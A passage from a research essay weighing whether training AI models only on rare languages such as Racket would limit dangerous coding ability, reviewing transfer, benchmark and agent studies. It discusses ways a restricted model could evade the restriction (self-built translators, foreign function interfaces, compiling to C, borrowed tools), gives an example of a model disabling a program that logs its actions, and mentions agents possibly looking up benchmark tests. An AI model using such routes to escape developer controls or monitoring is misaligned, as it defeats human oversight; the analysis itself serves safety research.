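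In all of these experiments, the model was trained on billions of tokens of the target language. The results show that a second language can make a model better at one it is already learning, but not that C# alone would teach it any Java.

### Practising in one language

Current models learn to program through both pretraining and *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a problem many times, tests check each attempt, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Skill learned through reinforcement learning might transfer especially well between languages, because this training rewards correct solutions and the solution to a hard problem is mostly algorithm.

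Wu and colleagues found that skill hardly transferred between languages. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 6,617 competition problems, using a different language in each run, and tested it on 377 other problems in Go, PHP and Ruby. Training in the target language steadily improved the results, while training in the ten other languages improved them only a little on average and sometimes made them worse. Llama could already write all three target languages, so a lack of basic syntax knowledge can't explain the weak transfer.

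The researchers' explanation is that training data rarely contains the same program in two languages. Translations are common in ordinary text. They cite an estimate that 0.34% of the pretraining data for PaLM, an earlier Google model, contained sentences alongside their translations, for a total of over 30 million pairs. But a code file almost always contains only one language, and people use different languages for different jobs, so a Python script that trains a language model is unlikely to have a counterpart in Ruby.

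Their remedy, Parallel-SFT, adds a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. A larger model translated Python solutions to 3,111 problems into seven other languages, and the researchers kept the translations that passed the tests. They then fine-tuned Llama on 142,000 of these solutions, mixed with general instructions in English, so that its training data included every problem solved in all eight languages. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second model on the same number of solutions in the same eight languages, but with each problem solved in only one language. They fine-tuned a third model on solutions in a single language.

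After reinforcement learning in C++, the second model did better in Go, PHP and Ruby than the third, and the model with parallel solutions did best. When Python was the source language, parallel solutions led to better results in the other fine-tuning languages than training directly in those languages. They did not measurably reduce performance in Python itself, where the model with parallel solutions solved 12.4% of the problems and the model without them solved 12.5%.

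The finding that practice in one language can leave a model no better in another it already knows is encouraging for the proposal. But the models were small by current standards, solved only about one problem in eight, and did not use the long reasoning of current systems, so stronger models might transfer more skill between languages. The remedy also required few resources. A restricted model's developer would have no reason to apply it, but anyone who could fine-tune the model on paired Racket and Python programs might make much of its Racket skill available in Python.

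### What the models have in common inside

Researchers also study transfer by checking whether a model represents different languages in a shared form. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) had two Llama models translate programs between seven languages. They used the *logit lens*, which converts the state of a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there.

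While one of the models translated a loop from Java to Rust, its middle layers produced words such as "range", "until" and "interval". These are ordinary English words or keywords of other languages such as Python, Go and Ruby, not of Java or Rust. Across all the translations, English words were most common in the later middle layers, and words from the target program replaced them towards the final layers. Neurons (the network's individual units) that responded to only one programming language were mostly in the last few layers.

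A restricted model would still learn English. If it also worked out its programs in something close to English before turning them into Racket, fairly little of its programming skill might be specific to Racket. This is speculative, because both Llama models had learned many programming languages and may have a shared middle stage only for that reason.

In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) looked for language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1-8B (one of the two models Kargaran and colleagues studied) and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Neurons that mattered mainly for one of five mainstream languages made up less than 0.7% of Llama's neurons and 0.5% of Qwen's. Switching off the neurons for one language sharply reduced the model's ability to write that language but had little effect on the others. In a preliminary test on Llama that used an older method of classifying neurons,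 switching off the 1% that responded to all five languages reduced the score in each language to zero.

That last result is less informative than it looks, because it would be the same if those neurons were necessary for producing any text at all. The small number of language-specific neurons doesn't mean a new language is easy to learn, either. Llama may store its knowledge of Python's libraries in neurons that also do other work, and it needed an enormous amount of Python code to acquire that knowledge.

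*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares individual constructs in Python and Rust. For each construct, such as a for loop, Wilam wrote many prompts that contained it and differed in everything else, then recorded which neurons were active in all of them. He could match seven constructs across the two languages. A Qwen code model with about 7 billion parameters used some of the same neurons in both languages for six of the seven, and a similar DeepSeek model did so for all seven. The overlap was nearly twice as large in the DeepSeek model, so it depends on the model as well as on the languages.

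There is also evidence that code models don't represent programs in a form common to all languages. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Utpala, Gu and Chen, which found that these representations generalize little across languages. Kargaran and colleagues found that the amount of sharing depends on the language. In Llama 3.1, they couldn't isolate neurons that affected only Java or only C#, but they could do this for most of the other languages. Python was less closely aligned with the other languages than Java or C# was.

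Wu and colleagues' measurements may be the most relevant to a restricted model. They took 312 programs, each written in Go, PHP and Ruby, and checked whether the model represented each program more like its translation than like the other programs. None of the fine-tuning data included these three languages. The match was weakest after fine-tuning on one language, better after fine-tuning on eight, and best after fine-tuning on parallel solutions.

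This suggests that a model trained only on Racket would have less portable skill than an ordinary model, because it would never have to separate an algorithm from the Racket way of writing it. It also suggests a drawback to pooling several low-adoption languages to get more data. A model that learned Racket, OCaml, Prolog and Pascal would have to find what they have in common, and might then pick up Python more easily. Both points are inferences from fine-tuning experiments on models that already knew many languages.

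### From rare languages to mainstream ones

Most research on transfer starts from a mainstream language, because its usual purpose is to improve models in languages with little data. Yun and colleagues tested transfer from Java and Python to Kotlin, Haskell, Swift and AppleScript. Cassano and colleagues' translation method, MultiPL-T, also starts from Python. A restricted model would have to transfer skill in the other direction, from Racket to Python, and the results for Python and Java show that success in one direction doesn't guarantee success in the other.

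The closest evidence for this direction comes from Baltaji and colleagues' study, which reports averages over all source languages. The model was fine-tuned separately on each of 20 languages other than Java, and its average score for recognising equivalent Java programs was 0.86, compared with 0.44 before fine-tuning. Since no score can exceed 1, at most five of the 20 languages can have failed to improve the score. At least eight of the 20 are little used or esoteric (Haskell, D, Nim, Fortran, Awk, Lisp, Pascal and Brainfuck), so at least three of these must have improved the model's results on Java, and probably most of them did.

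This shows that a model can learn a task from examples in a rare language and then perform it in a mainstream one. CodeT5 had already learned Java in pretraining, so it only needed to learn the task from the Haskell examples, and the result isn't evidence that it learned anything about Java from them.

A more direct test would be to train a model from scratch on a low-adoption language and then ask it to write Python. The closest result is still the one from Athiwaratkun and colleagues, whose Java-only and JavaScript-only models scored close to zero in Python. There is far more Java and JavaScript code than Racket code, and if a large amount of Java doesn't enable a model to write Python, a small amount of Racket is unlikely to. But models of that size and date wrote poor code in any language.

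Skill in other languages seems to transfer especially poorly to Python. Python ranked last among the ten target languages common to all four of Baltaji and colleagues' tasks. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it gained least from other languages, and models translated into it less well than in other directions. These results might have separate causes. But if they reflect something about Python itself, a restricted model might remain poor at Python for longer than at Java or C#, which resemble each other and many other languages more closely. That would protect software written in Python but not the large amount written in Java, C# or C++.

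### Languages the model has never read

The other large gap in the evidence concerns *zero-shot transfer*, in which a model performs a task in a target language without any training on that task in that language. This has worked impressively well in human languages. For instance, a model fine-tuned to answer questions in English can often answer them in German. But Wu and colleagues note that this works provided the model saw the target language in pretraining. The model in this example already knew some German and only had to learn the task. A restricted model would not know any Python, so these results don't show whether it could transfer its skills to Python.

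Baltaji and colleagues' results include a partial exception. CodeT5 scored about as well on three target languages it had not seen in pretraining (Kotlin, Rust and C++) as on the seven mainstream ones it had. The unseen languages averaged 0.81 against 0.84 for recognising equivalent programs, and 0.78 against 0.80 for repair. In the other two tasks, they did very slightly better.

So a model can do useful work on programs in a language it was never trained on. In all of these tasks, though, the model is given the program, and in three of them it only has to make a judgement about it. Much of Kotlin looks like Java, and much of C++ is C, so these languages were more familiar to CodeT5 than Python would be to a model trained only on Racket. The result suggests that a restricted model could make some sense of mainstream code it is given, which might help it look for weaknesses in that code.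 The result provides little evidence about whether the model could write such code.

The best evidence on writing code is still that Giagnorio and colleagues' models failed almost completely in Gleam and MoonBit, which suggests that general programming skill hardly carries over to a new language without help. But GPT-5 improved in Idris with feedback, which suggests that feedback can let a capable model use that skill.

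### How much general skill a restricted model would have

How well skill carries over depends mainly on how much code the model learned from, and less on the language of that code. No transfer experiment has used a restricted model, so what follows is inference.

If the developer uses only existing Racket or Gleam code, the model would probably have little general skill. It would also lack the training on mainstream languages like Java and Python that improved StarCoder's results in languages like Haskell and Swift. It might know common algorithms from English descriptions and be able to write short functions, but it would probably be unreliable at tasks that require many steps to fit together.

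If the developer translates a large mainstream corpus into Racket, the model could have most of the general skill of an ordinary one. Learning from a single programming language doesn't seem to be a serious handicap. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the models that read only Python predicted Python slightly better than nearly all of those that also read another language. Training on Java alone did make models worse at predicting Java, but a developer could probably make up the difference with more data. A translated corpus would also remove one of the obstacles that Wu and colleagues describe, because the Racket code would cover the same tasks that people use Python for, from websites to machine learning.

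Both models would probably fail at first on almost any substantial Python program. The model trained on natural code would fail partly because it could barely program. The model trained on translated code would know how to solve many of the problems and lack only Python's syntax, libraries and idioms, which it could learn from manuals and error messages.

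## Can a model work in a language that was missing from its training?

On its own, a model can write little more than trivial functions in a language that was missing from its training. The best agents of early 2026 solved nearly every problem in languages where unaided models had failed almost completely, but they had an interpreter to run their code, a short description of the language and many attempts. These agents had also already learned Python, JavaScript and Rust, and they relied heavily on them. A restricted model would have only Racket or a similar language to rely on, and nobody seems to have tested whether that would be enough.

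### Unaided attempts

Giagnorio and colleagues tested four models in Gleam and MoonBit, two no-resource languages. The models failed almost all the hard tasks and solved between 5% and 20% of the tasks in two easier sets. Some of the easier tasks require almost no knowledge of the language. One is to write a MoonBit function that returns the volume of a cube. The prompt includes the function's first line, so the model only has to write `return l * l * l;`, which would also be correct in Java. A restricted model could probably solve a few Python tasks the same way, since English text contains plenty of ordinary arithmetic.

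Most of the failures were grammar errors. About two-thirds of GPT-4o's failed programs weren't valid Gleam or MoonBit, and for o3-mini in Gleam the share was as high as 90%. In the languages the models knew, grammar errors usually caused less than 10% of failures, although in Java they caused about 30%. A program with grammar errors never runs, so these failures are weak evidence about whether the model had found a correct solution.

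The models were also old, and they had to get each program right without running it. The results are therefore a fair measure of what such models know about a missing language, but they don't reliably indicate what a newer model could do after some practice.

### Manuals, examples and extra training

The simplest way to help a model with a new language is to put information about the language in the prompt. Giagnorio and colleagues tried this in three ways. In one, they searched a collection of documented functions for the five most similar to the task and showed them to the model as examples. In another, they had a small model plan the task in plain English and turn each step into a question, such as how to sort a list. They then searched the official documentation for the five passages most relevant to each question, and the small model summarised them.

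The last was a manual covering everything the benchmark tasks required. GPT-4.1 condensed the relevant documentation, and the researchers checked the condensed version against the original. Because they wrote the manual with the test tasks in mind, they treat its results as a rough upper limit on what material in the prompt can achieve.

They also trained models on the little code that exists. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, on the hard tasks:

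| Help given | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Five similar examples | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Passages from the documentation | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Manual written for these tasks | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuning on documented functions | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pretraining on all available code and documentation | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Further pretraining plus instruction-following weights | 26.1% | 32.6% |

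The manual helped little on hard tasks, even though it contained all the necessary facts. On the easier tasks, it raised the same model's scores in MoonBit to 32% and 39%. A model can evidently read how a language works and use one or two features correctly, but it makes mistakes when a longer program requires many at once. This is mildly encouraging for the proposal, since it suggests that giving a restricted model a Python manual wouldn't be enough to make it a competent Python programmer. But Qwen had only one attempt at each program, and the number of attempts matters a great deal.

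Further pretraining worked much better, because the model could learn from whole files instead of a few passages. It has a drawback, which is that it tends to damage a model's ability to follow instructions. Giagnorio and colleagues therefore applied it to the *base model*, the version that has only learned to predict text, and restored the missing ability by arithmetic on the weights (another name for the parameters):

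final weights = base weights after training on Gleam + (instruct weights − original base weights)

The instruct weights come from the version that the original developer had already trained to follow instructions. The difference in brackets represents what that training changed, and adding it takes almost no compute. Averaged over two models and both languages, pass@1 on the hard tasks was about 15.6% after further pretraining and about 25% once the difference was added.

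MoonBit scores rose higher than Gleam scores, although the MoonBit training data contained half as many tokens. MoonBit's designers meant it to be easy for AI models to use, and its function definitions look much like Rust's. A model may need less training to learn a language that resembles one it has already been trained on. If so, a model trained on Racket would start at a disadvantage in Python.

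Anyone who wanted to train a restricted model on Python would have hundreds of times as much code as these researchers had. But they would need access to the model's weights, and they would start with a model that had learned to program from Racket alone. A restricted model that users can only reach through its developer's service would have to learn Python from what it reads and tries while working.

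### Languages that are difficult on purpose

Esoteric languages are a harsher test. In EsoLang-Bench, Sharma and Chopra gave five models 80 problems in each of five such languages. The problems are divided into four difficulty levels of 20, ranging from adding two integers to classical exercises like finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program must pass all six tests to count as correct. Every prompt included documentation for the language, so the models didn't have to rely only on what they had learned in training.

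The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 9 of the 80 (11.2%). GPT-5.4 reached that score in Befunge-98 with up to five rounds of feedback from the interpreter. Every problem solved in these languages was among the 20 easiest. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. Extra attempts didn't help much either. With eight attempts per problem and no feedback, the highest score was 8.8%.

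The models failed in two ways. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, whose programs are grids of characters that the interpreter reads in changing directions, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing. It would choose a reasonable algorithm but then move Brainfuck's memory pointer one cell too far or send the Befunge-98 interpreter in the wrong direction.

In the other three languages, between 70% and 100% of GPT-5.4's programs failed before they could run. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, but the model kept putting visible characters in them. Shakespeare programs read like plays, and the model let characters speak before introducing them. Unlambda programs consist of functions applied to other functions, and the model got the notation for applying them wrong.

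Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to a lack of training data. They argue that GPT-5.4 wrote more invalid programs in languages with less public code, and that leading models can solve olympiad mathematics, so difficulty alone shouldn't hold them to single-digit scores. But the first pattern isn't consistent, because by their own count Befunge-98 has fewer public repositories than Whitespace (86 against 125), and GPT-5.4's Befunge-98 programs were mostly valid. The comparison with mathematics shows only that models can solve hard problems in a familiar notation, not that Brainfuck would be easy for a model that had read a lot of it. Brainfuck has eight commands and no variable names, and experienced human programmers also find it hard to sort a list in it. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that to separate the effect of scarce training data from that of difficulty, researchers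 would have to invent a language and control how much of it a model sees in training.

This confound makes EsoLang-Bench a poor guide to how a restricted model would do in Python. Python's designers wanted it to be readable, and it uses English words for most of its structure, so a low score in Brainfuck probably exaggerates how much trouble a capable model would have with Python. Gleam and MoonBit are a better comparison because they are new but otherwise ordinary languages.

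Examples are more useful when a new language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite a 2025 study by Wang and others, in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a compressed relative of Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. A restricted model trained on Racket would benefit similarly from examples of other Lisp languages, such as Clojure, but much less from examples of Python or Java.

### Learning from a compiler

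A compiler checks a program before it runs and reports any errors it finds. Most of the failures in Gleam and MoonBit were grammar errors, which a compiler catches, but those models did not get its feedback. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested how much this feedback helps. GPT-5's improvement from 39% to 96% in Idris, a language with an unusually strict compiler, comes from this study. For example, the type of a list in Idris can include its length, which lets the compiler reject a program that might read past the end.

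They gave GPT-5 all 56 Idris exercises from Exercism, a website for practising programming, and tried several kinds of help separately:

| Help given | Exercises solved, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| One round of failed tests from the website | 27 |
| Five rounds of failed tests from the website | 27 |
| A guide to common errors, written by GPT-5 from its own mistakes | 30 |
| The official Idris manual | 34 |
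| Up to 20 rounds of compiler errors and failed tests | 54 |

For comparison, GPT-5 solved 45 of the 50 exercises that were also available in Python, and 35 of the 47 available in Erlang, a less common language. With the compiler's help, it did at least as well in Idris as on its first attempt in Python.

The compiler was so useful because of the kinds of errors GPT-5 made most often. In its first attempts, GPT-5 used 123 names that didn't exist, such as functions missing from the Idris library, and 111 times it used a name that could refer to more than one thing. Only 11 errors were mismatched types, the part of Idris that is supposed to be difficult. The compiler identifies the exact function in a program that doesn't exist, while a manual only lists the available ones. On the harder exercises, GPT-5 spent most of the 20 rounds getting the program to compile and needed few further corrections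 once it did.

The comparison with the manual isn't quite fair, because GPT-5 had up to 20 attempts with the compiler and only one with the manual. No run allowed 20 attempts without compiler messages. However, five rounds of failed tests were no better than one, so repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. In the compiler loop, GPT-5 could also see which local tests failed before it submitted anything, which made success easier. Idris is also scarce rather than absent, with 2,275 public repositories. GPT-5 could already solve 39% of the exercises, and Li and Krishnamachari warn that it may have seen some of the published solutions in training.

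A restricted model learning Python in this way would get less help, because Python reports many errors only when the faulty line runs. A misspelt function name in a rarely used part of a program can go unnoticed for a long time. Java, Rust and C# have compilers that catch such errors before the program runs, so a restricted model might learn those languages faster than Python, at least for short programs.

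### Agents with files and an interpreter

The largest improvement came when researchers let models work as agents. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) reused the EsoLang-Bench problems in four of the five languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in a language in order. It could create files, run programs without limit, and keep its files from one problem to the next. It also had a short reference card listing the language's commands, some useful patterns and common mistakes.

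For each problem, an agent could submit up to three programs. A submission revealed how many of the six hidden tests the program had passed, but not what the tests were. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 | 86.9 |
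| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 | 11.3 |

"Xhigh" is a setting that makes GPT-5.4 reason for longer. Sharma and colleagues ran every combination three times, and the number of problems solved never varied by more than two. Anyone can download the benchmark's tests, so an agent could have raised its score by looking them up. This is an unlikely explanation for the best results, because the session logs record the agents building and debugging their own solutions.

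GPT-5.4 xhigh had also taken the earlier test, where its best scores were 11.2% in Befunge-98, 6.2% in Brainfuck, 2.5% in Shakespeare and zero in Whitespace. Its training hadn't changed between the tests, so a low score from a model that can't run its code is weak evidence that the model will stay unable to use a language. The Whitespace results also show that a lack of training data can be a misleading guide to difficulty. Whitespace has about one-sixteenth as many public repositories as Brainfuck, and no model had solved a Whitespace problem before. With tools, it was the easiest of the four languages, or tied for easiest, for every agent.

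### Writing a program that writes the program

The best agents often wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck program, rather than writing Brainfuck directly. This method is called *metaprogramming*, with Python as the *host language* and Brainfuck as the *target language*.

Brainfuck's memory is a long row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` change the number in the cell, and square brackets repeat the commands between them until the current cell is zero. A programmer has to remember where the pointer is at every step, because one arrow too many makes everything after it act on the wrong cells. A few lines of Python can take over this bookkeeping:

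```python
class BF:
    def __init__(self):
        self.code = ""
        self.pos = 0

    def goto(self, cell):
        step = cell - self.pos
        self.code += ">" * step if step > 0 else "<" * -step
        self.pos = cell

    def move(self, src, dst):
        self.goto(src)
        self.code += "[-"
        self.goto(dst)
        self.code += "+"
        self.goto(src)
        self.code += "]"
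```

At the start of a program, `move(0, 3)` produces `[->>>+<<<]`. This takes one from cell 0, adds one to cell 3, and repeats until cell 0 reaches zero. Whoever uses `move` no longer has to count arrows. They can use it to build a function that adds two digits, then one that adds long numbers, then one that prints the result, and they can reuse each function in every later program.

Claude Opus 4.6 arrived at this method by itself on the fourth Brainfuck problem, which asks for the sum of two integers. It had written the first three programs by hand. Its first attempt at the fourth, a handwritten program of 1,884 characters, failed. It then wrote a Python library much like the one above, though far more complete, and used it to produce a Brainfuck program of 24,500 characters that passed every test. A cell can't hold a number above 255, so the library stores each decimal digit in a separate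 cell and keeps track of the sign, which makes the program long. Opus kept using the library for later problems. When a generated program failed, it corrected the Python and regenerated the program instead of editing the Brainfuck.

GPT-5.4 xhigh wrote a library with a similar structure. For Whitespace, Opus wrote an 84-line generator before the first problem rather than after a failure, presumably because a program made of invisible characters is hard to edit.

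To measure how much metaprogramming mattered, Sharma and colleagues forbade it. Opus then solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 29 instead of 79. Their scores also fell sharply in Befunge-98. The ban may have removed more than metaprogramming, because the researchers enforced it by taking away general access to the command line, which an agent also needs to write scripts that test its programs. Even so, 29 problems is 36%, about six times what GPT-5.4 had solved in Brainfuck with five rounds of feedback. Practice with the target language therefore accounts for some of the improvement, and metaprogramming for most of the rest.

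The choice of host language made little difference. In Brainfuck, Opus solved 64 problems with Python as the host, 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust. GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 79, 77 and 79. This finding bears most directly on the proposal because it means the method doesn't depend on knowing Python. Sharma and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a familiar general-purpose language, and Racket is also a general-purpose language.

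Still, all three host languages have far more public code than Racket, and Opus did worst with Rust, which has the least of the three. An inexpensive experiment would be to have the same agents write their generators in Racket, OCaml or Gleam. This would show how well an agent has to know a language to use it as a host, though not what a restricted model could do.

### Why the weaker agents failed

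Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5 had the same tools and also knew Python, but they solved hardly any Brainfuck problems. Sharma and colleagues tested whether they merely hadn't thought of metaprogramming. They gave Haiku, GPT-5.4 mini and Sonnet a written account of the strategy, based on what Opus had done. It told them to write a generator, build reusable parts, store numbers as decimal digits and test everything before submitting. In a further run, the agents also received a small library of working Python code for building Brainfuck programs, without any solutions to the problems. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

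| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and code library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Advice made almost no difference. The agents accepted the strategy but wrote faulty generators, skipped unusual cases in testing, or went back to patching the Brainfuck code by hand. With the library, Sonnet did as well as Opus had without help, and GPT-5.4 mini did nearly as well. Haiku still couldn't combine the parts into working programs.

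More chances to run their code didn't help the weakest agents either. As the researchers raised the limit from three runs per problem to unlimited, Opus improved in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, while Haiku stayed near zero. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as much generated text as Sonnet used, because it found a reusable method early that made later problems less work.

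This supports the claim that weak programming skill is a better safeguard than ignorance of a particular language. As far as anyone can tell from outside, Haiku and Opus were about equally ignorant of Brainfuck, but they differed in general programming skill. A restricted model that had learned from a few hundred million tokens of natural Racket code would probably be a much weaker programmer than Haiku, so it would be unlikely to build the machinery that Haiku couldn't use even when researchers supplied it.

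But there are two reasons for caution. Haiku solved 81% of the problems in Whitespace, so a weak agent can still learn a simple language from a page of documentation. A restricted model can also use tools that somebody else built. Sonnet solved 12 problems without a library and 64 with one that it could not have written itself, and such a library only has to be written once. Any current model could help a user write tools for producing Python from Racket, and the user could then give them to a restricted model.

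A developer also couldn't judge the risk from ordinary programming tests. Kimi K2.5 and Opus scored 83.9% and 84.7% on LiveCodeBench, which uses problems from programming competitions, but averaged 11.3% and 86.9%, respectively, in the esoteric languages. A restricted model's Racket scores would likewise be a poor guide to how quickly it could pick up Python, so the developer would have to test that directly.

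### Using Racket to reach Python

None of these experiments shows that a restricted model could learn Python. A restricted model would have to move from a tiny language it knows well to an enormous one, whereas the agents moved from languages they knew well to tiny ones. One can at least work out what the task would involve for the translated version of the proposal, in which the model learns from a large amount of mainstream code converted into Racket.

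A Racket program can produce Python in the same way that a Python program can produce Brainfuck. This function translates simple Racket expressions:

```racket
(define (to-python e)
  (match e
    [(list 'if c a b)
     (format "(~a if ~a else ~a)"
             (to-python a) (to-python c) (to-python b))]
    [(list op a b)
     (format "(~a ~a ~a)" (to-python a) op (to-python b))]
    [_ (format "~a" e)]))
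```

The translator turns the Racket expression `(if (< x 0) 0 (+ x 1))` into `(0 if (x < 0) else (x + 1))`, which is correct Python. To write the translator, the model needs to know that Python puts the condition in the middle of a conditional expression and puts operators between the values they apply to. Each additional language feature takes a few more lines. A model with ordinary general skill could probably work through a Python manual, check every rule against an interpreter, and build a translator that handles loops, functions and lists. It could then solve problems in Racket and translate the solutions into Python.

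A capable restricted model might learn to write Python directly after a few dozen error messages, without metaprogramming. Metaprogramming was necessary in Brainfuck because Brainfuck programs are long and fragile, but Python was designed to be easier to write. In the Shakespeare programming language, whose programs are made of English sentences, the strongest agents mostly wrote the code directly and still did well.

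Libraries would be harder, because ordinary Python programs call thousands of library functions, each with its own name, arguments and quirks, whereas all eight Brainfuck commands fit on the reference card. A translator doesn't supply those details, so the model would have to look up each function, try it and write down what it learned. GPT-5's trouble with names that don't exist in Idris suggests that this would be the slowest part. The EsoLang-Bench and Idris problems are short textbook exercises, so neither study shows how an agent would cope with a large program in an unfamiliar language. Nobody knows how many of Python's libraries a restricted model would already understand from prose about them or from their translated equivalents in Racket.

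The model would also lose what it had learned unless it could keep its files. Opus's Brainfuck library was stored in its workspace, not in its weights, so an agent starting in an empty workspace would have had to build it again. A developer could therefore slow a restricted model down by clearing its files between tasks, withholding Python manuals, and giving it a computer with no Python interpreter. These precautions can be used with any model, but they could be more effective with a restricted one, because an ordinary model can write working Python without saved files, manuals or an interpreter. Learning by trial and error also produces many failed programs. If the model practised on a machine the developer monitored, the developer would have a good chance of noticing repeated Python errors from a system meant to write Racket.

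## Which dangerous abilities depend on knowing a mainstream language?

Few dangerous abilities depend entirely on knowing a mainstream language. A restricted model would have the most trouble reading and changing existing software, such as a web server in C or a training program in Python. It would have little trouble running its own code, because programs in low-adoption languages can do nearly everything programs in Python or C can. Some of the most serious concerns about AI, such as help with biological weapons, involve little programming.

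### What a harmful ability consists of

Harmful uses of software combine general problem-solving, knowledge of particular systems, and a means of running code. For example, to switch off a Python program that records the model's actions, a model has to make a plan, detect when a step fails, and try something else. It also needs knowledge of how the recording program works and how the operating system starts and stops it, as well as a way to run commands or code on that machine.

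The restriction would probably weaken problem-solving if the model learned only from existing Racket code, but not if it learned from a large translated corpus. The effect on knowledge of particular systems is harder to assess, because the model would never have read the source code of Linux or a popular web server but would have read English descriptions of how they work. If the developer translated open-source web servers into Racket for training, the model would also learn how those servers work from their code, and would miss only what that code looks like in C.

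### Running code from a low-adoption language

Training a model on a low-adoption language hardly affects its means of running code, because a processor runs machine code whatever language the programmer used. According to Nim's documentation, the compiler for Nim, a little-used language, translates a program into C files and then uses an ordinary C compiler to turn them into an executable. It can also produce C++, Objective-C or JavaScript. A model that writes Nim can therefore produce working C without knowing C.

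Gleam and MoonBit, the two no-resource languages from earlier, work similarly. Gleam compiles to JavaScript and Erlang, a language for servers. MoonBit's *Foreign Function Interface (FFI)* supports JavaScript, C, an experimental route to machine code, and two forms of WebAssembly, a compact format that browsers and other host programs can run.

Programs in these languages can also call libraries from mainstream ones. This Gleam declaration makes Erlang's sorting function available:

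```gleam
@external(erlang, "lists", "sort")
pub fn sort_list(items: List(Int)) -> List(Int)
```

The rest of the program can then use `sort_list` like any other Gleam function. Gleam's website advertises access to thousands of Erlang and Elixir libraries, and a Gleam program compiled to JavaScript can use JavaScript packages in the same way. Nim programs can call C libraries, and MoonBit's manual shows how to call C's standard function for opening a file.

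Programs in some low-adoption languages can also use Python libraries. MoonBit has a tool that starts a Python interpreter inside a MoonBit program and can load any Python module. Mojo, a newer language with Python-like syntax, can import existing Python modules, as Mojo's *Python interoperability* explains. Gleam can call Elixir code, and Dashbit's *Embedding Python in Elixir, it's Fine* describes running Python inside Elixir.

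These connections let the model use mainstream libraries, but it still has to know what is in them. The Gleam declaration above requires the module's name, the function's name and its input and output types. According to Gleam's documentation, the compiler can't check whether the external function exists. A restricted model would probably invent many names, as GPT-5 did in Idris.

MoonBit lets programmers write JavaScript functions directly inside a MoonBit file, and Gleam packages often include small Erlang or JavaScript files. This makes the training data harder to clean, because keeping the embedded code teaches the model some of the languages the developer is trying to keep out, but removing it leaves incomplete programs.

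The attacker's choice of language matters even less in an attack over a network, because a message has the same effect on a server whether a Racket program or a Python program sent it.

### Translating what the model writes

If a harmful program did have to be in a mainstream language, someone could have another model translate it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an idea of how well models can now translate code. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. In May 2026 he had Anthropic's Claude convert Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, a fairly new language with manual memory management, into Rust. This took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

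He first spent three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's usual patterns in Rust, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version, at least two others looked for errors, and another corrected it. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the copies finished the translation in about two days, but none of it compiled, and they took roughly 12 hours to fix about 1,600 compiler errors. They spent much of the remaining time getting the tests to pass.

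The translation passed all of Bun's existing tests on every platform, but it introduced 19 faults that Sumner knows of, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always evaluates its expression, while Rust's `debug_assert!` skips it in the released version of a program. One such expression did necessary work, so skipping it broke a feature. Racket and Python have similar differences, such as the number 0 counting as true in a Racket condition and false in a Python one.

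Anthropic owns Bun and sells the model, so this is a company's account of its own product. The project also had unusually good conditions. A human expert monitored it for most of the 11 days, and its tests, which made over a million checks, were in TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. A program from a restricted model would rarely come with such tests. But attackers may not need them. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack's success is enough to show that it works.

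At Bun's price per line, translating a 2,000-line program would cost about $600, so translation is a weak obstacle for a user who has the restricted model's output and access to an ordinary model. That user could also ask the ordinary model to write the program directly. The restricted model adds to the danger only if it is more capable or less likely to refuse than the ordinary model, or if the ordinary model would refuse to write the program but would translate it after failing to detect its purpose. The restriction is more useful against a model acting on its own, because the model would first have to get access to a translator.

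### Finding flaws in other people's software

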